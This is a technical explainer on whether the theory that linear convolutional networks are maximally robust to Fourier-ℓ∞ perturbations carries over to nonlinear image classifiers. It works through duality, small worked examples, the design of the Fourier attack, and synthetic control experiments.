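# Tests of Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness predictions on nonlinear convolutional networks

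## What the theory of linear convolutional networks predicts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks can mislabel an image they had classified correctly after changes to its pixels that a person hardly notices. Most research limits either the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of all the changes together (the ℓ2 norm). Another option is to limit the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. Any pattern of pixel changes is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and this norm is the strength of the strongest wave. A perturbation with a small Fourier-ℓ∞ norm may contain every frequency, as long as each wave is weak.

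Interest in this norm comes largely from *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021), which proved that a very simple convolutional network, after ordinary training, is as robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations of its training data as any linear classifier can be. A convolutional network is one whose layers slide a patch of weights, the kernel, across the image and record how well it matches at each position. The network in the theorem has two layers and no activation function, the nonlinear step that normally follows a layer, so it computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Networks used in practice are nonlinear and usually deeper, and researchers commonly test them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Whether they share this property has to be tested by experiment, which requires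 an exact prediction.

### Margins and dual norms

A linear classifier for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum, w·x. The classifier here has no constant offset, like the networks in the theorem. It classifies a training point correctly when the score y(w·x) is positive. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm, the score becomes y(w·x) + y(w·δ), and the attacker wants the second term to be as negative as possible.

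How negative it can get depends only on w and ε. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Since −δ is always as small as δ, the attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖∗ whichever label the point has, and by no more. So the point survives every allowed perturbation exactly when

y(w·x) > ε‖w‖∗.

The break-even size is y(w·x)/‖w‖∗, which is the distance from the point to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm. The smallest such distance over the training set is the classifier's margin.

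A maximally robust classifier is one with the largest margin in its family. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes neither the classifier's answers nor its margin, so we can scale w to make y(w·x) = 1 at the nearest training point. The margin is then 1/‖w‖∗, so maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖∗ subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training point. This result holds for any norm. Faghri and colleagues take it from *Robust Optimization*, a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski.

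The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so robustness to ℓ2 perturbations calls for weights with a small ℓ2 norm, as in a support vector machine. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε shifts each one by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, has a different target: it fixes ε beforehand and minimises the average loss on the worst perturbations of that size. Faghri and colleagues point out that if ε is too large, the best solution is to predict the more common label for every input. Finding a maximally robust classifier means maximising ε instead of fixing it, but this requires separable training data, meaning that some classifier in the family labels every point correctly. This condition usually holds for large modern networks.

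### The same argument in frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a row of d pixels as d coefficients, one per frequency:

F(x)[k] = (1/√d) Σₚ x[p] exp(−2πi·pk/d), for k = 0, …, d−1.

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave and its phase fixes where the crests fall; coefficient 0 is the constant part, the overall brightness. The factor 1/√d makes the transform orthonormal, which means that it preserves lengths and inner products. One can therefore compute w·δ from the pixels or from the coefficients and get the same number. (Some software leaves the factor out, and then a given ε means something else.)

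Suppose the attacker can use any perturbation δ whose Fourier coefficients all have magnitude at most ε. In the frequency domain, w·δ is a sum with one term per frequency, and the attacker can maximize each term separately. Frequency k contributes at most ε|F(w)[k]|, when the phase of the perturbation lines up with that of the weights. The maximum damage is therefore ε times the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the magnitudes |F(w)[k]|. This makes the Fourier-ℓ1 norm the dual of the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm.

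The argument allows complex perturbations, but pixel changes must be real. The Fourier coefficients of a real vector at frequencies k and d−k have equal magnitudes and opposite phases. The worst perturbation takes its phases from w, which is real, so its coefficients pair in the same way and it transforms back into real pixel changes. This perturbation has strength ε at every frequency the classifier uses, and its closed form is also the basis of the attack on nonlinear networks.

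### Which classifier training arrives at

With more pixels than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors w typically separate the two classes. The tendency of a training method and architecture to end at one of them rather than another is called implicit bias. Scaling up any separating w brings the exponential loss, Σ exp(−y(w·x)) over the training points, closer to zero, so the weights grow without bound during training and only their direction converges. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent on w itself converges in direction to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the largest ℓ∞ margin, and sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, leads to the largest ℓ1 margin.

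Architecture also matters, even when it doesn't change which functions a model can express. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with L−1 convolution layers and a final linear layer. Their convolutions are circular (the kernel wraps around the edge of the input) and full-width (the kernel is as large as the input). Multiplying the layers together gives a single weight vector, the end-to-end weights, which can be any vector with a suitable choice of kernels. A fully connected linear network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, can also produce any weight vector, so the two architectures represent exactly the same functions.

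Gradient descent nonetheless takes them to different places. For the fully connected network the limit is the largest ℓ2 margin, whatever the depth. For the two-layer convolutional network it is the solution of

minimise ‖F(w)‖₁ subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training point.

With L layers, the penalty becomes ‖F(w)‖ₚ with p = 2/L, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|v[k]|ᵖ)^(1/p). A penalty with p = 1 already favours vectors with few nonzero entries, and this preference gets stronger as p falls.

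The exponent 2/L arises because convolution in pixels is multiplication in frequencies, so each end-to-end coefficient F(w)[k] is a product of L numbers, one from each layer. In the space of layer weights, gradient descent is biased toward a small total sum of squares. For L factors whose product has magnitude c, the sum of squares is smallest when every factor has magnitude c^(1/L), and it then equals L·c^(2/L). Summed over frequencies, this gives L·Σ|F(w)[k]|^(2/L), which is twice the Fourier-ℓ1 norm when L = 2. The layers of a fully connected network are not tied to separate frequencies, so they can pass the whole vector along as a unit. The minimum sum of squares is then L·‖w‖₂^(2/L), which increases with the ℓ2 norm at any depth. This argument is an intuition and not a proof, because training may stop at a stationary point of the sum of squares that is not a stationary point of the corresponding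 penalty on w. Gunasekar and colleagues prove the result for w directly.

They also assume that the loss converges to zero, that the weights and the gradient with respect to w each converge in direction, and that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. Later work has removed some of these assumptions. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the weights converge in direction for a wide class of networks, including ones with convolutions and common activation functions, but not ones with biases or skip connections. Their proof covers gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. In the same limit, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, showed that the loss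 of a full-width linear convolutional network converges to zero if the initial weights meet a condition that can be checked before training. They still assume that the gradient with respect to w converges in direction. They claimed in an earlier conference version that they didn't need this assumption, but withdrew the claim after finding a mistake in the proof.

### The corollary, and why it stops at two layers

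Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network leads to the separator with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, and by duality that separator has the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. Faghri and colleagues therefore conclude that the network is a maximally robust linear classifier for Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, even when trained without adversarial examples.

With three or more layers, the exponent 2/L is below 1, and the penalty is only a quasi-norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Dual norms always satisfy that inequality, so ‖F(w)‖ₚ with p < 1 cannot be the dual of any norm on perturbations, and minimising the penalty does not by itself imply that the network maximises a margin. The minimisation problem is also no longer convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence only to a first-order stationary point, which can be worse than the global minimum.

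### A four-pixel example

The theory can be worked through by hand for a row of four pixels and a single training point, x = (3, 1, 3, 1), with label +1. With d = 4, the factor 1/√d is 1/2. Coefficient 0 is (3+1+3+1)/2 = 4, coefficient 2 is (3−1+3−1)/2 = 2, and the other two are 0, so F(x) = (4, 0, 2, 0). The point is mostly uniform brightness (coefficient 0), with a weaker alternating stripe (coefficient 2).

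In terms of Fourier coefficients, the score is w·x = 4F(w)[0] + 2F(w)[2]. A unit of weight at frequency 0 adds twice as much to the score as a unit at frequency 2, but both add the same amount to the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. So the separator with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm puts all its weight at frequency 0, which is the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) in pixels. The separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm points along x. The table adds two more classifiers for comparison.

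| End-to-end weights | Fourier-ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 3, 1), smallest ℓ2 norm | 3.33 | 4.47 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), a smallest ℓ1 norm | 3 | 4.24 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), stripe only | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each entry is w·x divided by the dual norm of w. For example, for the weights (3, 1, 3, 1), w·x is 20 and the three dual norms are 6, √20 and 8.

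The worst-case perturbations show why the first row is the best in its column. Against (1, 1, 1, 1), only the brightness coefficient matters, and the attacker has to lower it by 4. Against (3, 1, 3, 1), the attacker can change the brightness and stripe coefficients at once, and changing each by 3.33 is enough. When a classifier spreads its weight over more frequencies, a Fourier-ℓ∞ attacker has more coefficients to exploit.

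The training dynamics also explain the first two rows. In a plain linear model, every gradient step adds a positive multiple of x to w, so w ends up parallel to x. In the two-layer convolutional network, each layer's coefficient at frequency k grows at a rate proportional to |F(x)[k]| times the other layer's coefficient. Both layers' coefficients therefore grow exponentially in a shared time variable τ, like e^(4τ) at frequency 0 and e^(2τ) at frequency 2, and their products, the end-to-end coefficients, grow like e^(8τ) and e^(4τ). The stripe (frequency 2) keeps growing, but the ratio of the brightness (frequency 0) to the stripe increases without limit. Yun and colleagues prove the result for two layers and one training example without any convergence assumptions, provided that the first layer starts out larger than the second at each frequency present in the example.

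The same growth rates imply that training approaches the limit slowly. The stripe coefficient grows like the square root of the brightness coefficient, and the score grows only like the logarithm of the training time t. The ratio of the stripe coefficient to the brightness coefficient therefore falls like 1/√(log t), so squaring the number of training steps reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4. A network trained for any realistic time will fall between the first two rows of the table.

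The last row shows a problem that arises with depth. For p < 1, the penalty rises infinitely steeply as a coefficient leaves zero, so no small step from the stripe-only classifier toward using brightness lowers the penalty, and the classifier is a stationary point. With three or more layers, the theorem alone does not rule out this classifier as the limit, even though its Fourier-ℓ∞ margin is half the best possible.

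### Three claims to test

The theory yields three separate predictions about real networks, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The theory's claim about architecture is that a convolutional network has a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ margin than a fully connected network trained on the same data, as in the comparison above, where the margins were 4 and 3.33. Testing this requires training and attacking both networks.

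The optimality claim is that no other way of training the same family of networks gives a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ margin than standard training. This is the much stronger claim, and a single counterexample would refute it, such as an adversarially trained network of the same architecture with a larger margin.

The sparsity claim is that the end-to-end weights should have few large Fourier coefficients. It is the easiest of the three claims to check because it requires no attack, but it is indirect evidence of robustness. For example, the stripe-only classifier in the table has the sparsest possible weights, with a single nonzero coefficient, but the smallest margin of the four.

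For linear networks, the optimality claim nearly implies the architecture claim. Both architectures can represent every linear function, so a convolutional network with the largest possible margin is at least as robust as any fully connected one. Activation functions break this link because the two architectures then represent different sets of functions. A convolutional network could be more robust than a fully connected one and still be much less robust than the best convolutional network. Activation functions also break the duality argument, which requires the score at x + δ to equal the score at x plus a term that depends only on δ. Gunasekar and colleagues expected networks with many filters, pooling and activation functions to have a bias related to sparsity in frequency, but not exactly the same bias as linear networks, so the experiments test how closely the linear predictions hold.

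None of the three claims compares one kind of attack with another, so the corollary does not mean that convolutional networks resist Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks better than pixel attacks. In the first row of the table, the Fourier-ℓ∞ margin is 4 and the ℓ∞ margin is 2, but the same perturbation attains both. Subtracting 2 from each of the four pixels moves the input exactly onto the decision boundary, and this change has Fourier-ℓ∞ norm 4, ℓ2 norm 4 and ℓ∞ norm 2. The theory ranks classifiers within a column, and the ranking depends on the column. In the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns, the convolutional solution is worse than the fully connected one.

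For ℓ2 attacks that order always holds, because the fully connected linear network has the largest possible ℓ2 margin. For ℓ∞ attacks the order depends on the training data. With the training point (2, 1, −2, 1), for example, the Fourier-ℓ1 solution is (1, 0, −1, 0), and its ℓ∞ margin is 2, compared with 1.67 for the ℓ2 solution. A spatial attack on a pair of real networks may be informative about those networks, but the result would neither confirm nor refute the Fourier-ℓ∞ prediction.

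A model can generalise much worse under attack when its training algorithm favours a norm that doesn't suit the perturbations. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained linear models on Gaussian data with several algorithms. Without perturbations, the gap between training and test accuracy was similar for all of them. When they trained and tested against ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient descent, which favours a small ℓ2 norm, generalised worse than coordinate descent, whose bias toward a small ℓ1 norm suits the attack.

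Matching the norm still does not guarantee robustness on new data. The theory's margins are distances from training points, but experiments usually report accuracy on test images. Tsilivis and colleagues derived bounds on test error under ℓ∞ attack and found that the better constraint on the weights depends on the data. If the true labelling rule depends on most input coordinates but each input has only a few nonzero ones, constraining the ℓ2 norm gives a better bound than constraining the ℓ1 norm, even though ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞. So a network could have the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin on its training set, as the corollary requires, and still be less accurate than another network under attack on the test set.

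## How the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack works and how its size compares with spatial attacks

Testing the prediction on a nonlinear network requires searching for the worst perturbation whose Fourier coefficients all have magnitude at most ε. For a linear classifier, duality gives this perturbation in closed form. Nonlinear networks have no such formula, so Faghri and colleagues designed an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and applies the closed-form solution to each approximation.

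### One step of the attack

The linear approximation comes from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g·δ. Each step of the attack increases this quantity as fast as the norm permits:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current image.
2. Take its Fourier transform, F(g).
3. Set the magnitude of every coefficient to ε and keep its phase.
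4. Transform back to pixels, add the result to the image, and repeat.

The third operation maximizes g·δ for the same reason as in the linear case, where the phases came from the weights. The spatial version is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The Fourier attack works the same way on frequencies, using phases instead of signs because a phase is the complex counterpart of a sign.

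The two attacks can produce different perturbations from the same gradient. Suppose the gradient for a row of four pixels is g = (4, 1, 2, 1), whose Fourier coefficients are also (4, 1, 2, 1). The spatial attack adds ε(1, 1, 1, 1). The Fourier attack sets all four coefficients of its perturbation to ε, which transforms back to ε(2, 0, 0, 0) and changes only the first pixel. Both perturbations raise the loss by about 8ε and have an ℓ2 norm of 2ε, but each exceeds the other attack's limit by a factor of two.

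The result is a real image, as in the linear case, because the coefficients of a real gradient come in pairs with opposite phases, and giving both the magnitude ε preserves the pairing. In a 32×32 channel, four frequencies, including the constant part, are their own partners. Their coefficients are real, so keeping the phase means keeping the sign. Rounding errors leave tiny imaginary parts, which Faghri and colleagues discard. A coefficient of exactly zero has no phase, but the choice of phase there makes no difference to first order.

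### Projection and AutoAttack

One full-length step is optimal against a linear classifier. A nonlinear network's gradient changes as the input changes, so the attack takes several steps, and their sum can exceed the limit. The pseudocode in the workshop version by Faghri and colleagues adds a step of size ε each time and does not prevent this, so ten steps that push one coefficient in the same direction give it a magnitude of 10ε. Their appendix adds the missing projection onto the set of permitted perturbations.

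The projection limits the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient of the total perturbation to ε. It leaves coefficients within this limit unchanged and scales larger ones down to magnitude ε, keeping their phase. Clipping the real and imaginary parts separately at ε would be wrong because it would allow magnitudes up to 1.41ε. Paired coefficients shrink by the same factor, so the perturbation remains real. Because the orthonormal transform preserves ℓ2 distances, the result is also the closest permitted perturbation in pixel space, measured in ℓ2.

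Faghri and colleagues implemented the attack in AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. They used two of its components, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. APGD (automatic projected gradient descent) alternates gradient steps with projections. It starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. Adapting it to a new norm mainly requires replacing the step direction and the projection.

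The two components maximize different losses. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is very confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that rounding errors corrupt it. The attack ignores the gradient's overall size, but it needs accurate phases. APGD-DLR uses the difference of logits ratio, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the best competing score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so high confidence alone does not make its gradient vanish.

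Both components still depend on gradients, so they may miss an adversarial perturbation if the network's loss is nearly flat around an image but curves sharply a little farther out. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search, Square Attack, partly to catch such cases, but Faghri and colleagues list only the two APGD attacks. The accuracy they measure is therefore an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under the worst Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation.

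### A separate limit for each frequency

The attack can use a different limit ε[k] for each frequency k. The step then sets coefficient k to magnitude ε[k], and the projection uses a disc of radius ε[k]. Setting ε[k] to zero removes frequency k from the perturbation. The only restriction is that paired frequencies must have equal limits, so that the perturbation stays real-valued.

This makes it possible to confine the attack to a band of frequencies. Because human vision is more sensitive to some frequencies than others, Faghri and colleagues produced low-frequency perturbations with a limit of 45/255 and high-frequency ones with a limit of 15/255. Such attacks can show which frequencies a network relies on, but they don't test the theory's corollary, which applies when all frequencies have the same limit. With unequal limits, the dual norm becomes a weighted sum of magnitudes, which the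 two-layer linear network does not in general minimise.

### What each limit permits

Faghri and colleagues use ε = 8/255 for the Fourier attack, the customary limit for spatial ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but ε limits a different quantity in each attack. In the spatial attack, each colour value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full intensity, whereas in the Fourier attack ε limits the strength of a wave that extends over the whole image.

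A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. If the Fourier transform is orthonormal and acts on each channel separately, there are also 3,072 coefficients, and a perturbation has the same ℓ2 norm in pixels and in frequencies. The largest ℓ2 norm is therefore ε√3072 for both attacks, or 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The spatial attack reaches this norm by changing every value by ε, and the Fourier attack reaches it by giving every coefficient of the perturbation magnitude ε.

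By this measure the two sets of permitted perturbations, usually called norm balls, are equally large, but their shapes are very different. Changing a single value in one channel by c produces a wave of strength c/32 at every frequency, so the Fourier ball allows c up to 32ε. At ε = 8/255 this limit is 1.004, just enough to move the value across its full range. The limit applies to each channel separately, so the attack can change all three channels at once and turn a black pixel white.

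A uniform brightness shift is the opposite case. Raising every value in a channel by ε puts the whole change into coefficient 0, whose magnitude becomes 32ε, 32 times the limit. The largest uniform shift inside the Fourier ball is therefore ε/32, a quarter of one intensity step, compared with eight steps in the spatial ball. Rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would remove a quarter-step shift.

MNIST images have 28×28 pixels and one channel, so 28 takes the place of 32:

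| Change to one channel | Spatial ℓ∞ limit | Fourier-ℓ∞ limit, CIFAR-10 | Fourier-ℓ∞ limit, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single value | ε | 32ε | 28ε |
| A uniform shift | ε | ε/32 | ε/28 |
| One wave (height of the crest) | ε | ε/16 | ε/14 |

The limit for a wave is twice that for a uniform shift because a wave divides its strength between two paired coefficients.

On MNIST, ε = 8/255 lets the Fourier attack change one pixel by 0.88, and a limit of 1/28, about 9/255, would let it change that pixel by the full range. The usual spatial limit on MNIST is 0.3. The same limit in the Fourier norm would let an attacker change any eight pixels by the full range, but shift the mean brightness by at most 0.011. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm could reach 8.4, nearly that of a typical MNIST digit. A Fourier attack and a spatial attack with the same ε are therefore not generally equally severe.

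Most perturbations lie between these extremes, and among these too, neither the Fourier ball nor the pixel ball contains the other. If the Fourier coefficients all have magnitude ε but random phases, the pixel changes roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation ε, and the largest of the 3,072 changes is typically three to four times ε. If instead every pixel value changes by ε with a random sign, the largest Fourier coefficient is typically almost three times ε.

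In the workshop version, Faghri and colleagues argue that a perturbation can fool the network only if it exceeds the network's Fourier-ℓ∞ margin at some frequency, and that perturbations of only a few pixels do this. The first claim follows from the theorem, at least for training points. The second seems backwards, because a single-pixel change spreads its strength evenly over the frequencies and so has the smallest Fourier-ℓ∞ norm possible for its ℓ2 norm. A limit on the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm therefore allows changes to isolated pixels to be especially large in ℓ2 norm.

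### Normalisation and clipping

These numbers depend on the scaling of the transform. Without the orthonormal factor, each channel's coefficients would be 32 times larger, and ε = 8/255 would allow a total ℓ2 norm of only 0.054. The paper and the doctoral thesis that incorporates the work, Faghri (2022), *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, both include the factor in their definitions. This is consistent with Faghri and colleagues' description of the perturbations at 8/255 as visible in pixel space, since without the factor they would typically change a value by only a quarter of an intensity step.

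The paper gives its definition for a single row of d values and does not explain how it extends to three colour channels. Transforming all 3,072 values together would leave the maximum ℓ2 norm at 1.74 but raise the limit on the change to any single value from 32ε to about 55ε.

The paper also doesn't mention clipping, the step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. AutoAttack's standard attacks clip, so the Fourier version probably does too. Clipping matters more here than in a spatial attack because it can increase some Fourier coefficients and push the perturbation outside its ball, whereas it can't increase the spatial ℓ∞ norm. Projecting the perturbation back into the ball may then create new invalid pixel values. One safe remedy is to clip first and then shrink the whole perturbation by a single factor until its largest Fourier coefficient is within the limit. This keeps the pixel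 values valid, because the result lies between the original image and the clipped one, but it weakens the attack.

### Comparing the attacks through the gradient

The shapes of the balls alone do not determine which attack does more damage, because that also depends on the network. For very small ε, the gradient settles it. By duality, the best spatial perturbation raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ and the best Fourier perturbation raises it by ε‖F(g)‖₁. At equal ε, the Fourier attack's effect relative to the spatial attack's is

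R = ‖F(g)‖₁ / ‖g‖₁.

On CIFAR-10, R can range from 1/32 to 32. It reaches the minimum when the gradient is constant within each channel, and the maximum when only one value in the image has a nonzero gradient.

A gradient with no structure gives a useful reference point. Let its entries be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of an entry is σ√(2/π), or 0.798σ. The orthonormal transform keeps the mean square at σ², but a typical coefficient now has a real and an imaginary part, each with half the variance. The average magnitude of such a coefficient is σ√π/2, or 0.886σ. Therefore

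R ≈ 0.886 / 0.798 = π/(2√2) ≈ 1.11.

R exceeds 1 because most Fourier coefficients are complex, while pixel values are real. The magnitude of a complex Gaussian number combines two independent parts, so it is close to zero less often than that of a real one, and its average is nearer to its root mean square. The four coefficients in each channel that are always real lower R by less than 0.001. In a random direction, the Fourier ball extends about 11% farther than the spatial ball.

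A ratio well below 1.11 indicates that the gradient is sparser in frequency than in space, with a few waves accounting for much of it and its pixel values spread out. The theory predicts this pattern for the end-to-end weights of a linear convolutional network, which equal its gradient up to a constant factor. In the earlier example with the training point (3, 1, 3, 1), the convolutional solution (1, 1, 1, 1) has R = 0.5, the lowest value possible with four pixels. The fully connected solution (3, 1, 3, 1) has R = 0.75.

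Small departures of R from 1.11 mean little, because R depends on how concentrated the gradient is in space as well as in frequency. If every entry of the gradient has the same size and a random sign, R is about 0.89, although no frequency stands out. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, R rises above 1.11, even though the gradient is spread just as evenly across frequencies. Dividing ‖F(g)‖₁ by √d‖g‖₂ instead, where d is the number of entries in g, isolates concentration in frequency, because the result depends only on the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. This result is close to 0.89 for both the Gaussian and the random-sign gradient, and lower values indicate sparsity in frequency.

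Even a very low R does not show that convolution causes the sparsity. Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content, and the weights of a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero are a weighted sum of its training images. A fully connected network can therefore pick up an uneven spectrum from the data, as the value of 0.75 above illustrates. Attributing the sparsity to the architecture would require comparing convolutional and fully connected networks trained on the same images.

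The ratio also doesn't measure how robust a network is. Suppose two networks classify an image correctly with the same score. The first network's gradient has a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 10 and an ℓ1 norm of 20, while both norms are 2 for the second. The first has the lower ratio, 0.5 against 1, but a Fourier attack lowers its score five times as fast. The predictions about margins depend on the score divided by the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of its gradient. In an appendix, Faghri and colleagues show that for classifiers that are linear in a neighbourhood of each training point, maximal robustness means maximizing the smallest such quotient, provided the resulting perturbations stay within those neighbourhoods.

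That proviso is hard to meet at ε = 8/255, where a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss at the end of the attack. Even if a network is trained to have small gradients, its loss can curve sharply nearby, which makes both first-order estimates too optimistic, possibly by different amounts. R can predict which attack raises the loss faster at first, but finding out which causes more errors at 8/255 requires running the full iterative attacks. In a linear network, the gradient of the score is the same everywhere, so the first-order formulas for the score hold at any ε and one can check the attack against exact margins.

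## Linear convolutional networks as the control experiment

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training, so a test on nonlinear networks is hard to interpret without knowing how close a linear network gets to the predicted margin in a realistic number of steps. Faghri and colleagues measured this on synthetic data, for which standard software can compute the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin.

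### Random data with a known optimum

Each input is a vector of d = 100 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Another random vector of the same kind determines the labels. An input gets +1 if its inner product with that vector is positive and −1 if it is negative, so a linear classifier can always separate the data. Faghri and colleagues varied the number of training points n so that d/n went from 1 (100 points) to 32 (about three points), and averaged the results over three random seeds. They attacked only the training points, which are all that the theorem covers.

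With fewer points, the separating classifiers differ more, so it matters more which one training finds. For a single point x, the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin is the magnitude of the strongest Fourier coefficient of x, typically about 2.1 if x consists of 100 Gaussian numbers. A classifier reaches this margin by putting all its weight at that frequency. The classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, which points along x, has a Fourier-ℓ∞ margin of only about 1.13. In parallel experiments with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, Faghri and colleagues found that the differences between training methods grew with d/n.

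Gaussian inputs also lack the uneven spectrum of photographs, and the labelling rule depends on every frequency, so neither the inputs nor the rule biases a classifier toward low frequencies.

Faghri and colleagues compared three ways of finding a classifier:

- **The convolutional network.** They trained a two-layer linear network by gradient descent for 10,000 steps. Nothing in the loss mentions Fourier coefficients.
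- **Explicit regularisation.** They trained a plain linear model on the average loss plus λ‖F(w)‖₁, where λ is a small constant. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in 2004 that solutions of such problems approach the largest margin as λ goes to zero.
- **The exact solution.** They minimised ‖F(w)‖₁ subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 with CVXPY, a software library for convex optimisation. The problem is convex because the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is convex and the constraints are linear.

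Ordinary gradient descent is poorly suited to the second method because the penalty has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero. Faghri and colleagues instead used proximal gradient descent, which alternates between taking a gradient step on the loss alone and shrinking the Fourier coefficients. The shrinking step reduces the magnitude of every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. They tuned the settings of every method, trying 19 learning rates between 0.00001 and 50 and 15 values of λ between 10⁻⁷ and 10.

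The regularised model was about as robust as the exact solution, and the convolutional network was slightly less robust. Faghri and colleagues describe the network's convergence as slow. They plot the gap in robustness but don't state its size.

### Two ways to measure the largest ε

For a linear classifier, one can compute the margin directly from the scores and the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the end-to-end weights. (An appendix of the paper calls this the "Fourier-ℓ1 margin", after the norm of the weights. It is the same quantity as the Fourier-ℓ∞ margin here, which takes its name from the perturbation.)

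The other method is to search over a range of ε values, attacking every training point at each value and taking the largest ε at which the classifier still makes no mistakes. Faghri and colleagues used this search for their main plots and put the computed margins in the appendix.

On a linear classifier, the search and the computed margin should agree to within the spacing between the values of ε. If the search gave a clearly larger value, the attack would be missing perturbations that exist.

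Only the search carries over to nonlinear networks. Its result there can be too small by up to one spacing if the set of values is coarse, and it is too large by an unknown amount if the attack gets stuck. The result also depends entirely on the most vulnerable training point, so a single ambiguous or mislabelled image could determine it for a whole dataset.

### Why the network falls short

Faghri and colleagues suggest that the gap "might be due to limited training time". They are more definite that too few iterations caused a similar gap in the parallel experiments, where coordinate descent fell slightly short of the best ℓ∞ margin.

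With three training points, the exact solution needs at most three of the 51 distinct frequencies in a row of 100 numbers. Proximal gradient descent can set the coefficients of the other frequencies to zero. In the convolutional network, gradient descent only gradually makes them small relative to the needed coefficients, and a Fourier-ℓ∞ attacker can exploit them until then.

The four-pixel example, with the single training point (3, 1, 3, 1), shows roughly how long this takes. Suppose both layers start with the same coefficient α at the brightness and stripe frequencies and zero elsewhere. The end-to-end stripe coefficient is then always α times the square root of the brightness coefficient. With the exponential loss and very small steps, one can calculate the score at any training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), and from it the margin.

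| Starting coefficient α | Margin at time 10,000 | Margin at time 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.32 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 4 |

Training a hundred times longer hardly helps in either row. Starting with smaller weights helps a great deal, because the stripe coefficient is proportional to α when the brightness coefficient is held fixed. At time 1,000,000, the network in the first row is still slightly less robust than the ℓ2 solution, which has a margin of 3.33, even though theory guarantees that the network will eventually become more robust than that solution.

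We would therefore expect unfinished training to produce a small gap after 10,000 steps, so the tentative explanation is plausible. But running the experiment somewhat longer would be a weak test of it. A more informative test would be to vary the scale of the initial weights, which the paper's list of settings omits, and see whether the gap shrinks with it. The example has only one training point, so its numbers can't be applied to the Gaussian data.

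### What this means for nonlinear networks

The optimality claim is a theorem for linear convolutional networks, yet the regularised classifier is more robust than the trained linear convolutional network. When training time is finite, then, finding a single more robust network of the same architecture is not enough to refute the claim. A small deficit in a nonlinear network could also result from finite training time, and would be little evidence about the effect of activation functions.

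The comparison between architectures has a similar problem. In the first row of the table, a convolutional network is less robust than the fully connected solution because its initial weights were too large for the training time available. If two real networks start at different scales or fit their training data to different degrees, the more robust one may not have the more favourable implicit bias.

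Unfinished training can't explain every failure, though. The linear network got close to the optimum in 10,000 steps, so a large deficit in a nonlinear network needs further explanation, unless that network is much further from its own limit. An experiment with 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs can't rule out that possibility.

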